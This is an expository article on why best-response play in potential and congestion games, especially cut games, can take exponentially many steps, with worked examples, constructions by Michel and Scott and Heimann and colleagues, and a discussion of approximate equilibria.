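# Why best-response dynamics in potential games can take exponentially many steps, and how approximate equilibria are reached instead

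## What is a potential game, and why does best-response play always stop?

Game theory studies situations in which several people choose separately and the result for each depends on everyone's choices. In a potential game, a single number computed from all the players' choices goes down whenever any one player makes a change that helps them. Drivers picking routes through a road network play such a game. Robert Rosenthal found a large class of these games in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in 1996. If the players of a potential game take turns changing their choices to help themselves, they always stop eventually, but the number of steps can be exponential in the number of players.

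Each player has a finite list of strategies. A *state* is a choice of one strategy by every player, and each player has a cost in every state. (Some games use payoffs, which players want to maximise, instead of costs. Only the signs change.) An *improving move* is a change of strategy by one player that strictly lowers that player's cost while the others stay put. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the lowest cost given the others' current strategies, and in best-response play each player who moves switches to a best response. A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a state in which no player has an improving move. "Pure" means that players do not randomise over strategies.

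Some games have no such state. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The losing player can always win by turning their coin over, so best-response play cycles through the four states forever.

### Three travellers and five roads

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give a small routing game that is convenient to follow by hand. Players A, B and C each travel from S to T over one-way roads, and the delay on a road depends on how many of them take it:

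| Road | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Each of the three players can take one of three routes (SXT, SYT or SXYT), so there are 27 states. Suppose A takes SXYT, B takes SXT and C takes SYT. Then A pays 3 on SX (shared with B), 1 on XY and 5 on YT (shared with C), for a total of 9. B pays 3 on SX and 2 on XT, for a total of 5. C pays 4 on SY and 5 on YT, for a total of 9.

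C can lower its cost to 5 + 3 = 8 by switching to SXT, where it would be the third user of the first road and the second user of X to T. A's route then costs 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, but nobody now takes SYT, which would cost A only 4 + 1 = 5. After A switches to SYT, the costs are 5, 6 and 6. Play stops after these two moves because the other routes would cost A 7 or 11, and B and C 9 or 11. If A had moved first, switching to SXT for a cost of 6, play would have stopped after one move.

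### Rosenthal's potential

The routing game is a *congestion game*, in which each strategy is a set of resources and each resource $r$ has a delay $d_r(k)$ that depends only on the number $k$ of players using it. A player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources in the player's strategy. Delays normally rise or stay the same as more players use a resource, but the argument below does not require this.

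Write $n_r(s)$ for the number of users of resource $r$ in state $s$. Rosenthal's potential is

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_r \big( d_r(1) + d_r(2) + \dots + d_r(n_r(s)) \big).$$

Now let one player change strategy, and go through the resources.

- If the player uses a resource both before and after the move, or neither before nor after, its number of users stays the same. Its part of $\Phi$ does not change, and neither does the delay on it.
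- If the player leaves a resource that had $k$ users, the term $d_r(k)$ drops out of the sum. That is exactly the delay the player was paying there.
- If the player joins a resource that had $k$ users, the sum gains the term $d_r(k+1)$, which is exactly what the player will now pay there.

In total, $\Phi$ changes by the mover's new cost minus their old cost. Fabrikant and colleagues show this another way. Suppose the players arrive one by one, and each is charged the delays at the time they arrive. These charges add up to $\Phi$ in any order of arrival, so we can assume that the mover arrived last, and the last player's charge is their actual cost.

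In the routing example, the first road starts with two users and contributes 2 + 3 = 5. The other roads contribute 2, 1, 4 and 1 + 5 = 6, for a total of 18.

| State | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Sum of costs | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 5 | 9 | 23 | 18 |
| After C moves | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 17 |
| After A moves | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 15 |

The potential fell by exactly what each mover gained, 1 for C and 2 for A. The sum of all costs, in the next column, did not change when C moved, even though the move raised B's cost from 5 to 8. So the potential does not measure how well the players are doing as a group, and it can fall while some of them become much worse off.

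Best-response play always stops because every improving move strictly lowers $\Phi$, so play can never return to a state it has left, and there are finitely many states. It can stop only where no player has an improving move, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. *Computing Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Kesselheim, 2020) states that these equilibria are exactly the local minima of the potential, the states where no single player can lower the potential by changing strategy.

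The argument needs players to move one at a time. For example, two players might each want to be on the opposite side from the other but both start on the left. If they switch at the same time, they both end up on the right, no better off, and they can keep switching together indefinitely.

### Which games have an exact potential

Monderer and Shapley turned the property Rosenthal had found into a definition. A function $\Phi$ of the state is an *exact potential function* if, whenever one player changes strategy, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost (or payoff). The definition doesn't require congestion. Serna (2026), in *Games with pure equilibria*, applies the definition to the prisoner's dilemma, where two prisoners get 2 each for both staying quiet and 1 each for both informing, while a lone informer gets 3 and the other prisoner 0. An exact potential for this game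 is 1 when both are quiet, 2 when one informs and 3 when both do. Each player who switches to get a higher payoff also raises the potential, so the players end up both informing, which is the state with the lowest total payoff.

Congestion games nevertheless turn out to cover everything. Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is a congestion game in disguise. One can see why by a direct construction. If $\Phi$ is an exact potential, the difference between player $i$'s cost and $\Phi$ does not change when $i$ moves alone, so it depends only on what the others do. That splits each player's cost into a part common to all players and a part that the player cannot influence, and resources can reproduce both:

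- For the common part, create one resource per state and put it into the strategy that each player has in that state. All $n$ players use it together in that state and in no other, so let its delay be $\Phi(s)$ for $n$ users and 0 for fewer.
- For player $i$'s own part, create one resource per combination of the others' strategies. Put it into all of $i$'s strategies, and into every strategy of another player that departs from the combination. Player $i$ is then the sole user exactly when the others play that combination, so let the delay for one user be the required amount and the delay for more users be 0.

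The translation from a potential game to a congestion game is faithful, but it uses more resources than the game has states, so a short description of the potential game does not become a short description of the congestion game. The delays can also be negative or decrease as more players use a resource.

Fabrikant and colleagues point out that best-response play stops even if $\Phi$ and the mover's payoff change by different amounts, as long as they change in the same direction. Many more games have a potential in this weaker sense, including some that are not congestion games.

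### Cut games

Most of the slow examples in the literature come from the *cut game*, which is even simpler to state. The players are the vertices of a graph with weighted edges, and each player chooses one of two sides. An edge is cut if its ends are on different sides. Players want positive edges cut and negative edges uncut, so a positive edge joins two enemies and a negative edge joins two friends. When a graph has both kinds of edge, the game is usually called a party affiliation game, as in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022). A player's cost is the total absolute weight of that player's uncut positive edges and cut negative edges.

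When a player switches sides, that player's satisfied edges become unsatisfied, the unsatisfied ones become satisfied, and every other edge stays as it was. So the total unsatisfied weight in the graph is an exact potential. A switch is an improving move exactly when more than half the weight of the player's edges is unsatisfied. *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* (Caragiannis and Jiang, 2022) describes the same game with positive weights and with payoffs in place of costs. A player's payoff is the weight of that player's cut edges, and the potential is the weight of the whole cut.

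Suppose three players form a triangle in which the edge between $a$ and $b$ has weight 3, the edge between $b$ and $c$ has weight 2, and the edge between $a$ and $c$ has weight 1. If all three start on the left, the potential is 6, and $b$'s uncut edges have total weight 5. When $b$ switches, both of those edges are cut, the potential drops to 1, and no player can gain by switching again. An equilibrium can also be a good deal worse than the best state. Suppose four players form a ring in which every edge has weight 1, with two neighbours on the left and the other two on the right. Each player has one cut edge and one uncut edge, so nobody gains by switching. This equilibrium leaves two edges uncut, although alternating sides around the ring would cut all four.

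The congestion game for a cut game is small, unlike the general construction above. Serna gives each positive edge of weight $w$ two resources, one for each side, with delay 0 for one user and $w$ for two. A player on the left uses the left resource of every incident edge, and a player on the right uses the right one. Two neighbours then each incur delay $w$ from their edge exactly when they are on the same side, and Rosenthal's potential is the uncut weight. For a negative edge, it is enough to swap the left and right labels at one end, so that the neighbours share a resource when their sides differ.

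### Two bounds on the length of play

Since no state occurs twice, the number of moves cannot exceed the number of states. With $n$ players and two strategies each, there are $2^n$ states, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred players.

The second bound uses the values of the potential. If every improving move lowers $\Phi$ by at least $\delta$, then

$$\text{number of moves} \le \frac{\Phi_{\max} - \Phi_{\min}}{\delta}.$$

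When all delays are whole numbers every gain is at least 1, and the range of the potential is itself the bound. Kesselheim works it out for congestion games with $n$ players and $m$ resources: at most $2mn$ times the largest delay in absolute value. In the routing game all the entries in the table of delays add up to 61, so play from any state ends within 61 moves. (Counting states is better there, with 27.)

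For an unweighted cut game, where every edge has weight 1, the second bound is low. The potential is the number of unsatisfied edges, and each move lowers it by at least one, so play stops within as many moves as the graph has edges. *Local approximation of the Maximum Cut in regular graphs* (2019) gives this argument. A graph on $n$ vertices has at most $n(n-1)/2$ edges, so a hundred players make at most 4,950 moves. Whole-number weights up to 10 would multiply this limit by at most ten.

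Large weights leave room for many more moves, because a number can be exponentially larger than the space needed to write it down. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) constructs, for each $k$, a cut game with $8k + 4$ players and $13k + 3$ edges, with weights between 1 and $2 \cdot 8^{k+1}$ in absolute value. At $k = 10$, the game has 84 players and 133 edges. Its heaviest weight is 17,179,869,184, which has only eleven digits, but the range of the potential leaves room for over 17 billion moves. At $k = 20$, there are 164 players and the heaviest weight has twenty digits, which leaves room for more than $10^{19}$ moves.

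"Polynomial" and "exponential" refer here to the length of the game's description: the number of players, the number of resources or edges, and the number of digits in the delays or weights. Play is polynomial if the number of moves never exceeds some fixed power of that length. It is exponential if the number of moves grows like $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of players and $c > 0$ is a constant, so that adding a fixed number of players doubles it. A bound that depends on the size of the weights, rather than their number of digits, is polynomial only while the weights are small. The description must also be compact, as Fabrikant and colleagues note, because a full table of payoffs has an entry for every state, and even searching through all the states would count as fast relative to the table's length.

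### Approximate equilibria

The second bound is weak because gains can be tiny, which suggests letting players ignore small ones. One option is an *additive $\varepsilon$-equilibrium*, in which no player can lower their cost by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ by moving alone. Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, prefer a relative threshold, under which no player can reduce their cost to less than $1 - \varepsilon$ times its current value. They compare this to charging players a percentage of their current cost to switch.

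Much of the later work expresses the relative threshold as a factor. A state is an *$\alpha$-approximate equilibrium* if no player can divide their own cost by more than $\alpha$ by moving alone, and a move that does so is an *$\alpha$-move*. The conversion is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 - \varepsilon},$$

so a threshold of 10 per cent is a factor of about 1.11, and a threshold of one half is a factor of 2. At the start of the routing example C could go from 9 to 8 and A from 9 to 6. A's option is the larger on either count, so the state is an additive 3-equilibrium and a 1.5-approximate equilibrium, with relative $\varepsilon = 1/3$.

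The additive and relative notions can give different results when costs differ in scale. Measuring the same delays in seconds instead of minutes changes the additive 3 to 180 but leaves the factor at 1.5. But a player who has a positive cost and could reduce it to zero violates every relative threshold, however small the saving.

In games with payoffs, an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium is a state in which no player can multiply their payoff by more than $\alpha$ by switching strategy. In general this condition differs from the one on costs, but the two coincide in cut games because switching sides exchanges a player's satisfied and unsatisfied weight. If 6 of a player's 10 units of weight are unsatisfied, switching lowers the cost from 6 to 4 and raises the payoff from 4 to 6, a factor of 1.5 in both cases. So in an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium of a cut game, at most a share $\alpha/(1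 + \alpha)$ of any player's weight is unsatisfied, which is half for an exact equilibrium and two thirds for $\alpha = 2$.

With an additive threshold, the range-over-gain bound applies directly once $\varepsilon$ replaces $\delta$. A relative threshold, such as 10 per cent of a player's current cost, sets no fixed minimum gain because the required gain shrinks with the cost.

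## How can play that always improves take exponentially many steps?

Large weights allow exponentially many moves, but they don't make play slow on their own. If we multiplied the weights 3, 2 and 1 in the triangle by a billion, play would still stop after the same number of moves. For play to be slow, the moves of some players must keep giving other players a reason to move again. Michel and Scott chose the weights of their cut game so that this happens. From one starting state, the game allows only one sequence of improving moves, and with 84 players that sequence has 354,290 moves.

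### Building the game

The players sit on levels, numbered from 0 at the bottom to $n$ at the top. Level 0 has only two players, $v_{0,1}$ and $v_{0,8}$, who start on opposite sides. Each higher level $m$ has eight players in a row, $v_{m,1}$ to $v_{m,8}$, who start on alternate sides, with $v_{m,1}$ on the same side as the first player of the level below. The edge between the $k$-th and the next player in the row has weight

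$$\big(7 - 2\lfloor k/2 \rfloor\big) \cdot 8^m,$$

where $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor$ is $k/2$ rounded down. So the seven weights along the row are 7, 5, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1 times $8^m$.

Six more edges link each level to the one below. Players 2, 4 and 6 each have an edge to the first player of the lower level, and players 3, 5 and 7 each have an edge to its last player. In both sets of three, the middle edge is negative. Two extra players, $w_1$ and $w_2$, start play at the top. The second column of this table gives the general weights, and the third gives them for $n = 1$, the smallest case with a full row.

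| Edge | Weight | With 12 players |
|---|---|---|
| $v_{m,1}$ to $v_{m,2}$ | $7 \cdot 8^m$ | 56 |
| $v_{m,2}$ to $v_{m,3}$, and $v_{m,3}$ to $v_{m,4}$ | $5 \cdot 8^m$ | 40 |
| $v_{m,4}$ to $v_{m,5}$, and $v_{m,5}$ to $v_{m,6}$ | $3 \cdot 8^m$ | 24 |
| $v_{m,6}$ to $v_{m,7}$, and $v_{m,7}$ to $v_{m,8}$ | $8^m$ | 8 |
| $v_{m-1,1}$ to $v_{m,2}$, $v_{m,4}$ and $v_{m,6}$ | $8^m$, $-8^m$, $8^m$ | 8, −8, 8 |
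| $v_{m-1,8}$ to $v_{m,3}$, $v_{m,5}$ and $v_{m,7}$ | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 |
| $v_{0,1}$ to $v_{0,8}$ | 7 | 7 |
| $w_1$ to $v_{n,1}$ | $8^{n+1}$ | 64 |
| $w_1$ to $w_2$ | $2 \cdot 8^{n+1}$ | 128 |

Without $w_1$ and $w_2$, the starting state would be an equilibrium. But $w_1$ starts on the same side as $v_{n,1}$, and the edge between them is slightly heavier than the edge from $v_{n,1}$ to its neighbour in the row, so $v_{n,1}$ gains by switching. $w_2$ starts on the opposite side from $w_1$, and the heavy edge between them keeps $w_1$ from switching.

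### Fourteen moves with twelve players

With 12 players, play goes as follows. The potential, which is the total unsatisfied weight, starts at 73.

| Move | Player | Cost before | Cost after | Gain | Potential after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $v_{1,1}$ | 64 | 56 | 8 | 65 |
| 2 | $v_{1,2}$ | 56 | 48 | 8 | 57 |
| 3 | $v_{0,1}$ | 16 | 15 | 1 | 56 |
| 4 | $v_{0,8}$ | 8 | 2 | 6 | 50 |
| 5 | $v_{1,3}$ | 41 | 40 | 1 | 49 |
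| 6 | $v_{1,4}$ | 40 | 32 | 8 | 41 |
| 7 | $v_{0,1}$ | 16 | 15 | 1 | 40 |
| 8 | $v_{0,8}$ | 8 | 2 | 6 | 34 |
| 9 | $v_{1,5}$ | 25 | 24 | 1 | 33 |
| 10 | $v_{1,6}$ | 24 | 16 | 8 | 25 |
| 11 | $v_{0,1}$ | 16 | 15 | 1 | 24 |
| 12 | $v_{0,8}$ | 8 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 13 | $v_{1,7}$ | 9 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| 14 | $v_{1,8}$ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Each of the eight players in the row moves once, in order, and the two players at the bottom move three times each. For example, $v_{0,8}$ starts with a cost of 1. Its cost rises to 8 when $v_{0,1}$ switches, falls to 2 when $v_{0,8}$ itself switches, and falls to 1 when $v_{1,3}$ switches. The cost then goes through 8, 2 and 1 twice more, ending where it began.

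### Why only one player can gain at a time

At every point in this sequence, exactly one player has an improving move. Michel and Scott prove this for any number of levels, and we can see why from the weights by considering four cases.

- **Players 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a row.** The edge to the previous player outweighs all of the player's other edges together. For player 2, for instance, it is 7 against 5 + 1, in units of $8^m$. So these players gain by switching only if they are on the same side as the previous player. They start on opposite sides, so this happens only when the previous player has just switched, and it stops being true as soon as they follow.
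- **Players 3, 5 and 7.** The edges to the two neighbours in the row have equal weight. At first both are cut and the player has no reason to move. Once the previous player has switched, one is cut and the other isn't, so they cancel out and the edge of weight 1 or −1 to the last player of the level below decides. That edge is satisfied until the last player below switches, which happens only when the lower level has finished moving.
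- **The first player of a lower level.** This player has three edges of equal weight to the level above and a lighter edge in its own row, so it gains by switching exactly when at least two of the three are unsatisfied. One is unsatisfied at the start. When player 2, 4 or 6 above switches, a second becomes unsatisfied. The first player then switches, which reverses all three and leaves one unsatisfied again.
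- **The two extra players.** The edge between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is cut from the start and is heavier than their other edges, so they never move.

The construction needs negative edges because the players below change sides on every pass. When $v_{1,5}$ is waiting, for example, $v_{0,8}$ is on the opposite side from where it was when $v_{1,3}$ was waiting, so the edge needs the opposite sign to have the same effect.

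Since there is only one improving move at each step, the sequence is the same whether we pick the player with the most to gain, pick at random or look ahead at the whole game. Requiring best responses doesn't change the sequence either, because a player with two strategies has only one possible switch, so every improving move is already a best response.

### How the length grows

Call the full sequence of moves on a level and everything below it a pass. A pass of level $n$ contains one move by each of the eight players in the row, and a complete pass of level $n-1$ after the moves of players 2, 4 and 6. If $L(n)$ is the number of moves in a pass, then

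$$L(n) = 3\,L(n-1) + 8, \qquad L(0) = 2.$$

Adding 4 to both sides gives $L(n) + 4 = 3\,(L(n-1) + 4)$. So $L(n) + 4$ triples with each level, starting from 6, and

$$L(n) = 6 \cdot 3^n - 4.$$

| Top level $n$ | Players | Edges | Heaviest weight | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 128 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | 1,024 | 50 |
| 5 | 44 | 68 | 524,288 | 1,454 |
| 10 | 84 | 133 | 17,179,869,184 | 354,290 |
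| 20 | 164 | 263 | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 20,920,706,402 |

Each level adds eight players and triples the number of moves, so the number of moves doubles for about every five players added. This is still far below the limit set by the range of the potential, which grows eightfold with each level.

### Scales and resets

Players on the lowest levels make most of the moves. In the game with 84 players, the ten players on the lowest two levels make 275,562 of the 354,290 moves. The two players on level 0 switch 59,049 times each, and the eight on the top level switch once each.

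The lower-level players can keep moving because each large-scale move by player 2, 4 or 6 lets the level below make another pass. During a pass, every player on the lower level switches an odd number of times and so ends up on the opposite side. Payoffs in a cut game depend only on which players share a side, so once everyone on a level has changed sides, the same edges within that level are cut as before. The next large-scale move then gives the level's first player a reason to switch again, which starts another pass.

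Play can take exponentially many steps even though every move lowers the potential, because a player on a higher level can gain from a move and still leave the first player on the level below worse off, by one unit more than a whole pass of that level uses up. In the 12-player game, when $v_{1,2}$ switches, its largest edge becomes satisfied, which lowers the potential by 56, and its other two edges become unsatisfied, which raises it by 48. The potential therefore falls by 8, but one of the two unsatisfied edges is the edge of weight 8 to $v_{0,1}$, so $v_{0,1}$ is worse off by 8. The next three moves lower the potential by 1, 6 and 1, which uses up exactly those 8 units.

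Over the whole sequence, the potential falls by $8^{n+1}$, the weight of the edge between $w_1$ and $v_{n,1}$. This decrease splits into eight equal parts of $8^n$. Five are the gains of players 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the top level. Each of the other three combines a decrease of $8^n - 1$ from one pass of the level below with a decrease of 1 from the move by player 3, 5 or 7 that follows it. The decrease from the pass below splits in almost the same way, and so on down to level 0, where a pass lowers the potential by 7.

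The weights must therefore span exponentially different scales. With 84 players, the largest gains are $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion, while 147,621 of the moves gain exactly 1. Some of the players making these small gains have very large costs. When $v_{10,3}$ moves, its cost falls from 5,368,709,121 to 5,368,709,120. No other player can gain at that point, so the sequence continues only if this player moves to reduce its cost by one unit in more than five billion.

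By the end of all these moves, everyone except $w_1$ and $w_2$ has switched an odd number of times, so the only edge whose status has changed is the one between $w_1$ and $v_{n,1}$. Only those two players end up with lower costs, and the other 82 players in the 84-player game have exactly the same costs as at the start.

The players would reach an equilibrium much faster if $w_1$ and $w_2$ switched sides together at the start. The edge between $w_1$ and $v_{n,1}$ would be cut, and every other edge would stay as it was. The result is the final state of the long sequence with left and right exchanged, so it is also an equilibrium. But neither player would make the first move alone. In the 12-player game, switching would raise $w_1$'s cost from 64 to 128, although $w_2$ would then gain 128 by following. Play is slow here because players move one at a time and never accept a temporary loss.

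### Some long sequences, or only long ones

An example can be slow in two senses, which *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) defines as follows for any problem in which one repeatedly makes small improvements.

- A problem has the *is-exp property* if there are infinitely many instances, each with a starting state, from which **some** sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long.
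- It has the *all-exp property* if there are infinitely many instances, each with a starting state, from which **every** such sequence is exponentially long.

They count a sequence as exponentially long if it has at least $2^{\sqrt[k]{|I|}}$ moves, where $|I|$ is the length of the instance's description and $k$ is a fixed whole number. The root is useful because the description includes the digits of the weights. In Michel and Scott's game, the number of edges and the number of digits in the larger weights both grow linearly with $n$, so the description's length grows like $n^2$. The number of moves is exponential in $n$, and therefore in the square root of the description's length.

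Changing a single weight in this game shows how different the two properties are. Suppose we reduce the weight between $w_1$ and $w_2$ to a quarter, from $2 \cdot 8^{n+1}$ to $8^{n+1}/2$. Now two players can gain at the start:

- If $v_{n,1}$ moves first, both of $w_1$'s edges are cut and $w_1$ has no reason to move. The long sequence then follows as before, with 354,290 moves for 84 players.
- If $w_1$ moves first, its edge to $v_{n,1}$ is cut and $v_{n,1}$ has no reason to move. Then $w_2$ switches to get away from $w_1$, and play stops after two moves.

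The original family of games shows that cut games have the all-exp property, while the altered family, from this starting state, shows only the is-exp property. In the altered games, a good rule for choosing who moves can avoid the long sequence. For instance, letting the player with the most to gain move first leads to the short sequence, because $w_1$ would gain four times as much as $v_{n,1}$.

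Even the all-exp property applies only to particular starting states. Play from other starting states in the same game can be short, and a method that isn't restricted to improving moves may find an equilibrium quickly, as the joint switch by $w_1$ and $w_2$ does.

### Earlier slow examples

The first examples came from research on neural networks in the late 1980s. In a symmetric network, each node is in one of two states and switches when the weighted influence of its neighbours favours the other state. Players in a cut game do essentially the same thing. *Steepest Descent Can Take Exponential Time for Symmetric Connection Networks* (Haken and Luby, 1988) constructs networks that take exponential time when the node whose switch helps most always goes next. *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating* (Goles and Martinez, 1989) presents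 networks of $n$ nodes that take at least $2^{n/6}$ steps to settle when nodes update one after another.

These results concerned particular update rules, so a better rule might still have been fast. Haken ruled this out in 1989 in *Connectionist Networks that Need Exponential Time to Stabilize*, by embedding a binary counter in a network that takes exponentially many steps to settle, whatever the order of updates. In a binary counter, the last digit changes at every step, the one before it at every second step, and so on. The lower levels of Michel and Scott's game repeat their moves in a similar way.

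Yannakakis and Schaffer (1991) proved the all-exp property by a more general method. They translated other local search problems into cut games in a way that preserves exponentially long sequences. The same translation shows that finding an equilibrium of a cut game is as hard as any problem in PLS, a general class of local search problems. But some players in the resulting graphs have very many edges, which left open whether every order of moves could take exponentially many steps on simpler graphs.

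Svatopluk Poljak showed that three edges per player are too few to make play exponentially long, and asked in 1995 whether four would be enough. *On the Power of Nodes of Degree Four in the Local Max-Cut Problem* (Monien and Tscheuschner, 2010) showed that four are enough. *The Complexity of Local Max-Cut* (Tscheuschner, 2012) gives the full proof, which has two stages. The first builds a counter with $12n + 13$ players in which one player can switch $2^{n+1}$ times. This counter has only the is-exp property, meaning that an exponentially long sequence exists, and Tscheuschner notes that very short sequences are also possible. The second stage adds many more players, who prevent the original ones from switching until a chosen rule gives them their turn. As a result, every sequence of improving moves must contain the long one.

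The second stage alone takes about 55 pages of Tscheuschner's thesis. Michel and Scott's game also has at most four edges per player, but its construction and proof take only about three pages. It needs no extra players to control the order, because the edges that pass moves between levels also make everyone else wait. The earlier games allowed several sequences of moves, all long, while this one allows only one.

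## How simple can a game be and still be slow?

In Michel and Scott's cut game, each player has two strategies and at most four neighbours. In October 2026, Heimann and colleagues constructed slow games in which the players stand in a line, so nobody has more than two neighbours, but each player needs five strategies.

### Five strategies on a line

The line has $2n+1$ players, in the order $b_0, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \dots, a_n, b_n$. Each pair of neighbours has a table that gives a payoff for each combination of their strategies, and both receive that payoff in full. Player $b_0$ also has a small payoff that depends only on its own choice. When a player switches strategy, the only payoffs that change are those it shares with neighbours and, for $b_0$, its individual payoff. The sum of all these payoffs, counting each shared payoff once, is therefore an exact potential. Players want higher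 payoffs, so every improving move raises the potential.

The $b$ players choose from the strategies 0 to 4 and the $a$ players from A to E. Everyone starts on 0 or A. With three players, play takes nine moves:

| Move | Payoff of $b_0$ alone | Shared by $b_0$ and $a_1$ | Shared by $a_1$ and $b_1$ | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20,002 | 90,000 | 110,102 |
| $b_1$ from 0 to 2 | 100 | 20,002 | 90,001 | 110,103 |
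| $a_1$ from A to B | 100 | 10,000 | 100,004 | 110,104 |
| $b_0$ from 0 to 1 | 101 | 10,000 | 100,004 | 110,105 |
| $a_1$ from B to C | 101 | 20,000 | 90,005 | 110,106 |
| $b_1$ from 2 to 3 | 101 | 20,000 | 90,006 | 110,107 |
| $a_1$ from C to D | 101 | 10,000 | 100,007 | 110,108 |
| $b_0$ from 1 to 0 | 100 | 10,002 | 100,007 | 110,109 |
| $a_1$ from D to E | 100 | 20,002 | 90,008 | 110,110 |
| $b_1$ from 3 to 1 | 100 | 20,002 | 90,009 | 110,111 |

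The choices of $a_1$ determine when $b_0$ can move:

- While $a_1$ plays B, their shared payoff is 10,000 whatever $b_0$ does. So $b_0$ considers only its own payoff, and switches from 0 to 1 to raise it from 100 to 101.
- While $a_1$ plays C, the shared payoff is 20,000 if $b_0$ plays 1 and nothing otherwise, so $b_0$ stays where it is.
- While $a_1$ plays D, the shared payoff is 2 higher if $b_0$ plays 0 than if it plays 1. This outweighs the loss of 1 in $b_0$'s own payoff, so $b_0$ switches back.

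In longer lines, $a_i$ does the same to all the players before it. Players $a_i$ and $b_i$ form level $i$. A forward pass takes $a_i$ from A to E and $b_i$ from 0 to 1, and a return pass takes them back. In each pass, $a_i$ plays B once and D once. The levels below make a forward pass while $a_i$ plays B and a return pass while it plays D. So each time a level completes a full cycle, forward and back, the level below completes two.

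Each pass also contains seven moves by $a_i$ and $b_i$ themselves. If $L_i$ is the length of a pass, including all the lower levels, then

$$L_i = 2L_{i-1} + 7, \qquad L_0 = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_i = 2^{i+3} - 7.$$

The whole game is one forward pass of the top level. With 41 players, it takes 8,388,601 moves.

Every move in a return pass must be an improvement, even though the pass undoes everything the forward pass gained. If the forward pass had $L$ moves and gained $L$ units, the return pass loses those $L$ units, and its own $L$ moves must gain $L$ more. The upper level's bonus must therefore be $2L$. The bonuses in the tables follow this rule, with 2 for $b_0$ in the example and 18 for a level whose pass takes nine moves.

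At every step, only one player can gain, and only by switching to one particular strategy. The line games therefore have the all-exp property, and requiring best responses doesn't change the sequence of moves. The player who moves always gains exactly 1, whereas the gains in Michel and Scott's game range from 1 to $8^n$. Slow play therefore doesn't require large gains, but this construction still needs large payoffs, with the largest table entries reaching about $10^{43}$ for 41 players.

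Heimann and colleagues first found a version with six strategies. They gave it to ChatGPT-5.6 Sol and asked whether five would be enough. The exchange led to the published game, and they then wrote a much shorter proof themselves.

Although play is slow, an equilibrium of a line game is easy to compute by dynamic programming. The method starts at $b_0$ and works along the line. For each strategy of the current player, it records the highest total that the tables so far can give, together with the earlier choices that give it. Moving on to the next player requires comparing 25 combinations, so 41 players require about 1,000 additions. The best total at the end of the line is the maximum of the potential, and a state that reaches it is an equilibrium because no player can raise the potential further.

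### Two strategies on a line

With two strategies per player, play on a line is always fast, however large the payoffs are. Heimann and colleagues give a short proof. Let $x_i$ be 0 or 1 depending on player $i$'s strategy. The potential then has the form

$$F(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i,j \text{ neighbours}} c_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

A player who switches from 0 to 1 gains $h_i$ plus the coefficients $c_{ij}$ of the neighbours who currently play 1. Switching back gains the negative of this. If the two coefficients are $c$ and $c'$, the sum over neighbours can only be 0, $c$, $c'$ or $c + c'$. The proof replaces the numbers with small ones without changing which moves are improvements:

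1. Rank the coefficients of the whole game by absolute value, and replace each with twice its rank, keeping its sign. The four possible sums stay in the same order, because their order depends only on the signs of $c$ and $c'$ and on how the two compare in absolute value.
2. Give each player a new whole number in place of $h_i$, so that the gain has the same sign as before in all four cases. There is always room for one because the new sums are even, which leaves an odd number free between any two of them.
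3. The new game has the same improving moves as the old one, but its potential takes whole-number values within a range of at most $3N^2 + 4N$, where $N$ is the number of players. Each move raises it by at least 1, so play ends within that many moves.

For $N = 41$ players, the limit is 5,207 moves. An earlier theorem by Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons gives a lower limit of $N(N+1)/2$, or 861 moves.

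The first step would fail with three neighbours, because ranks preserve comparisons between single numbers but do not always preserve comparisons with sums. For example, if the coefficients have absolute values 10, 4 and 3, the largest is greater than the sum of the other two, but their ranks are 3, 2 and 1, and 3 only equals 2 + 1.

*Exponential Steepest Ascent from Valued Constraint Graphs of Pathwidth Four* (2024) describes games in which the players form a line and alternately have two and three strategies. At least one improving path in these games is exponentially long, but nobody has shown whether three or four strategies are enough to make every path that long.

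### Two strategies and more neighbours

Poljak showed that play in cut games with three edges per player takes at most on the order of $N^2$ moves, while Michel and Scott showed that with four it can take exponentially many. With five, finding an equilibrium by any method is as hard as any problem in PLS. Cut games are a special case because their payoffs depend only on whether two players are on the same side. When pairs can have arbitrary payoff tables, Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons found exponentially long improving paths in games with at most three neighbours per player.

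Players with many neighbours don't necessarily slow play down. The limit of $N(N+1)/2$ moves holds for every tree (a graph without loops), including one in which a single player has hundreds of neighbours.

When a graph has loops, one player can be enough to make a long path possible. Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, construct a "windmill" of $2n$ triangles that all share one central player, with $4n+1$ players in total. If the central player never moved, the others would form separate pairs that each settle within a few moves. Because the central player can move, the longest path takes $10 \cdot 2^n - 9$ moves. The triangles come in groups of two, and the payoffs in each group are eleven times those in the group before. As a group goes through its moves, it twice reduces the central player's incentive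 to switch, bringing it to the scale of the next smaller group, and each time the smaller group can go through its full sequence.

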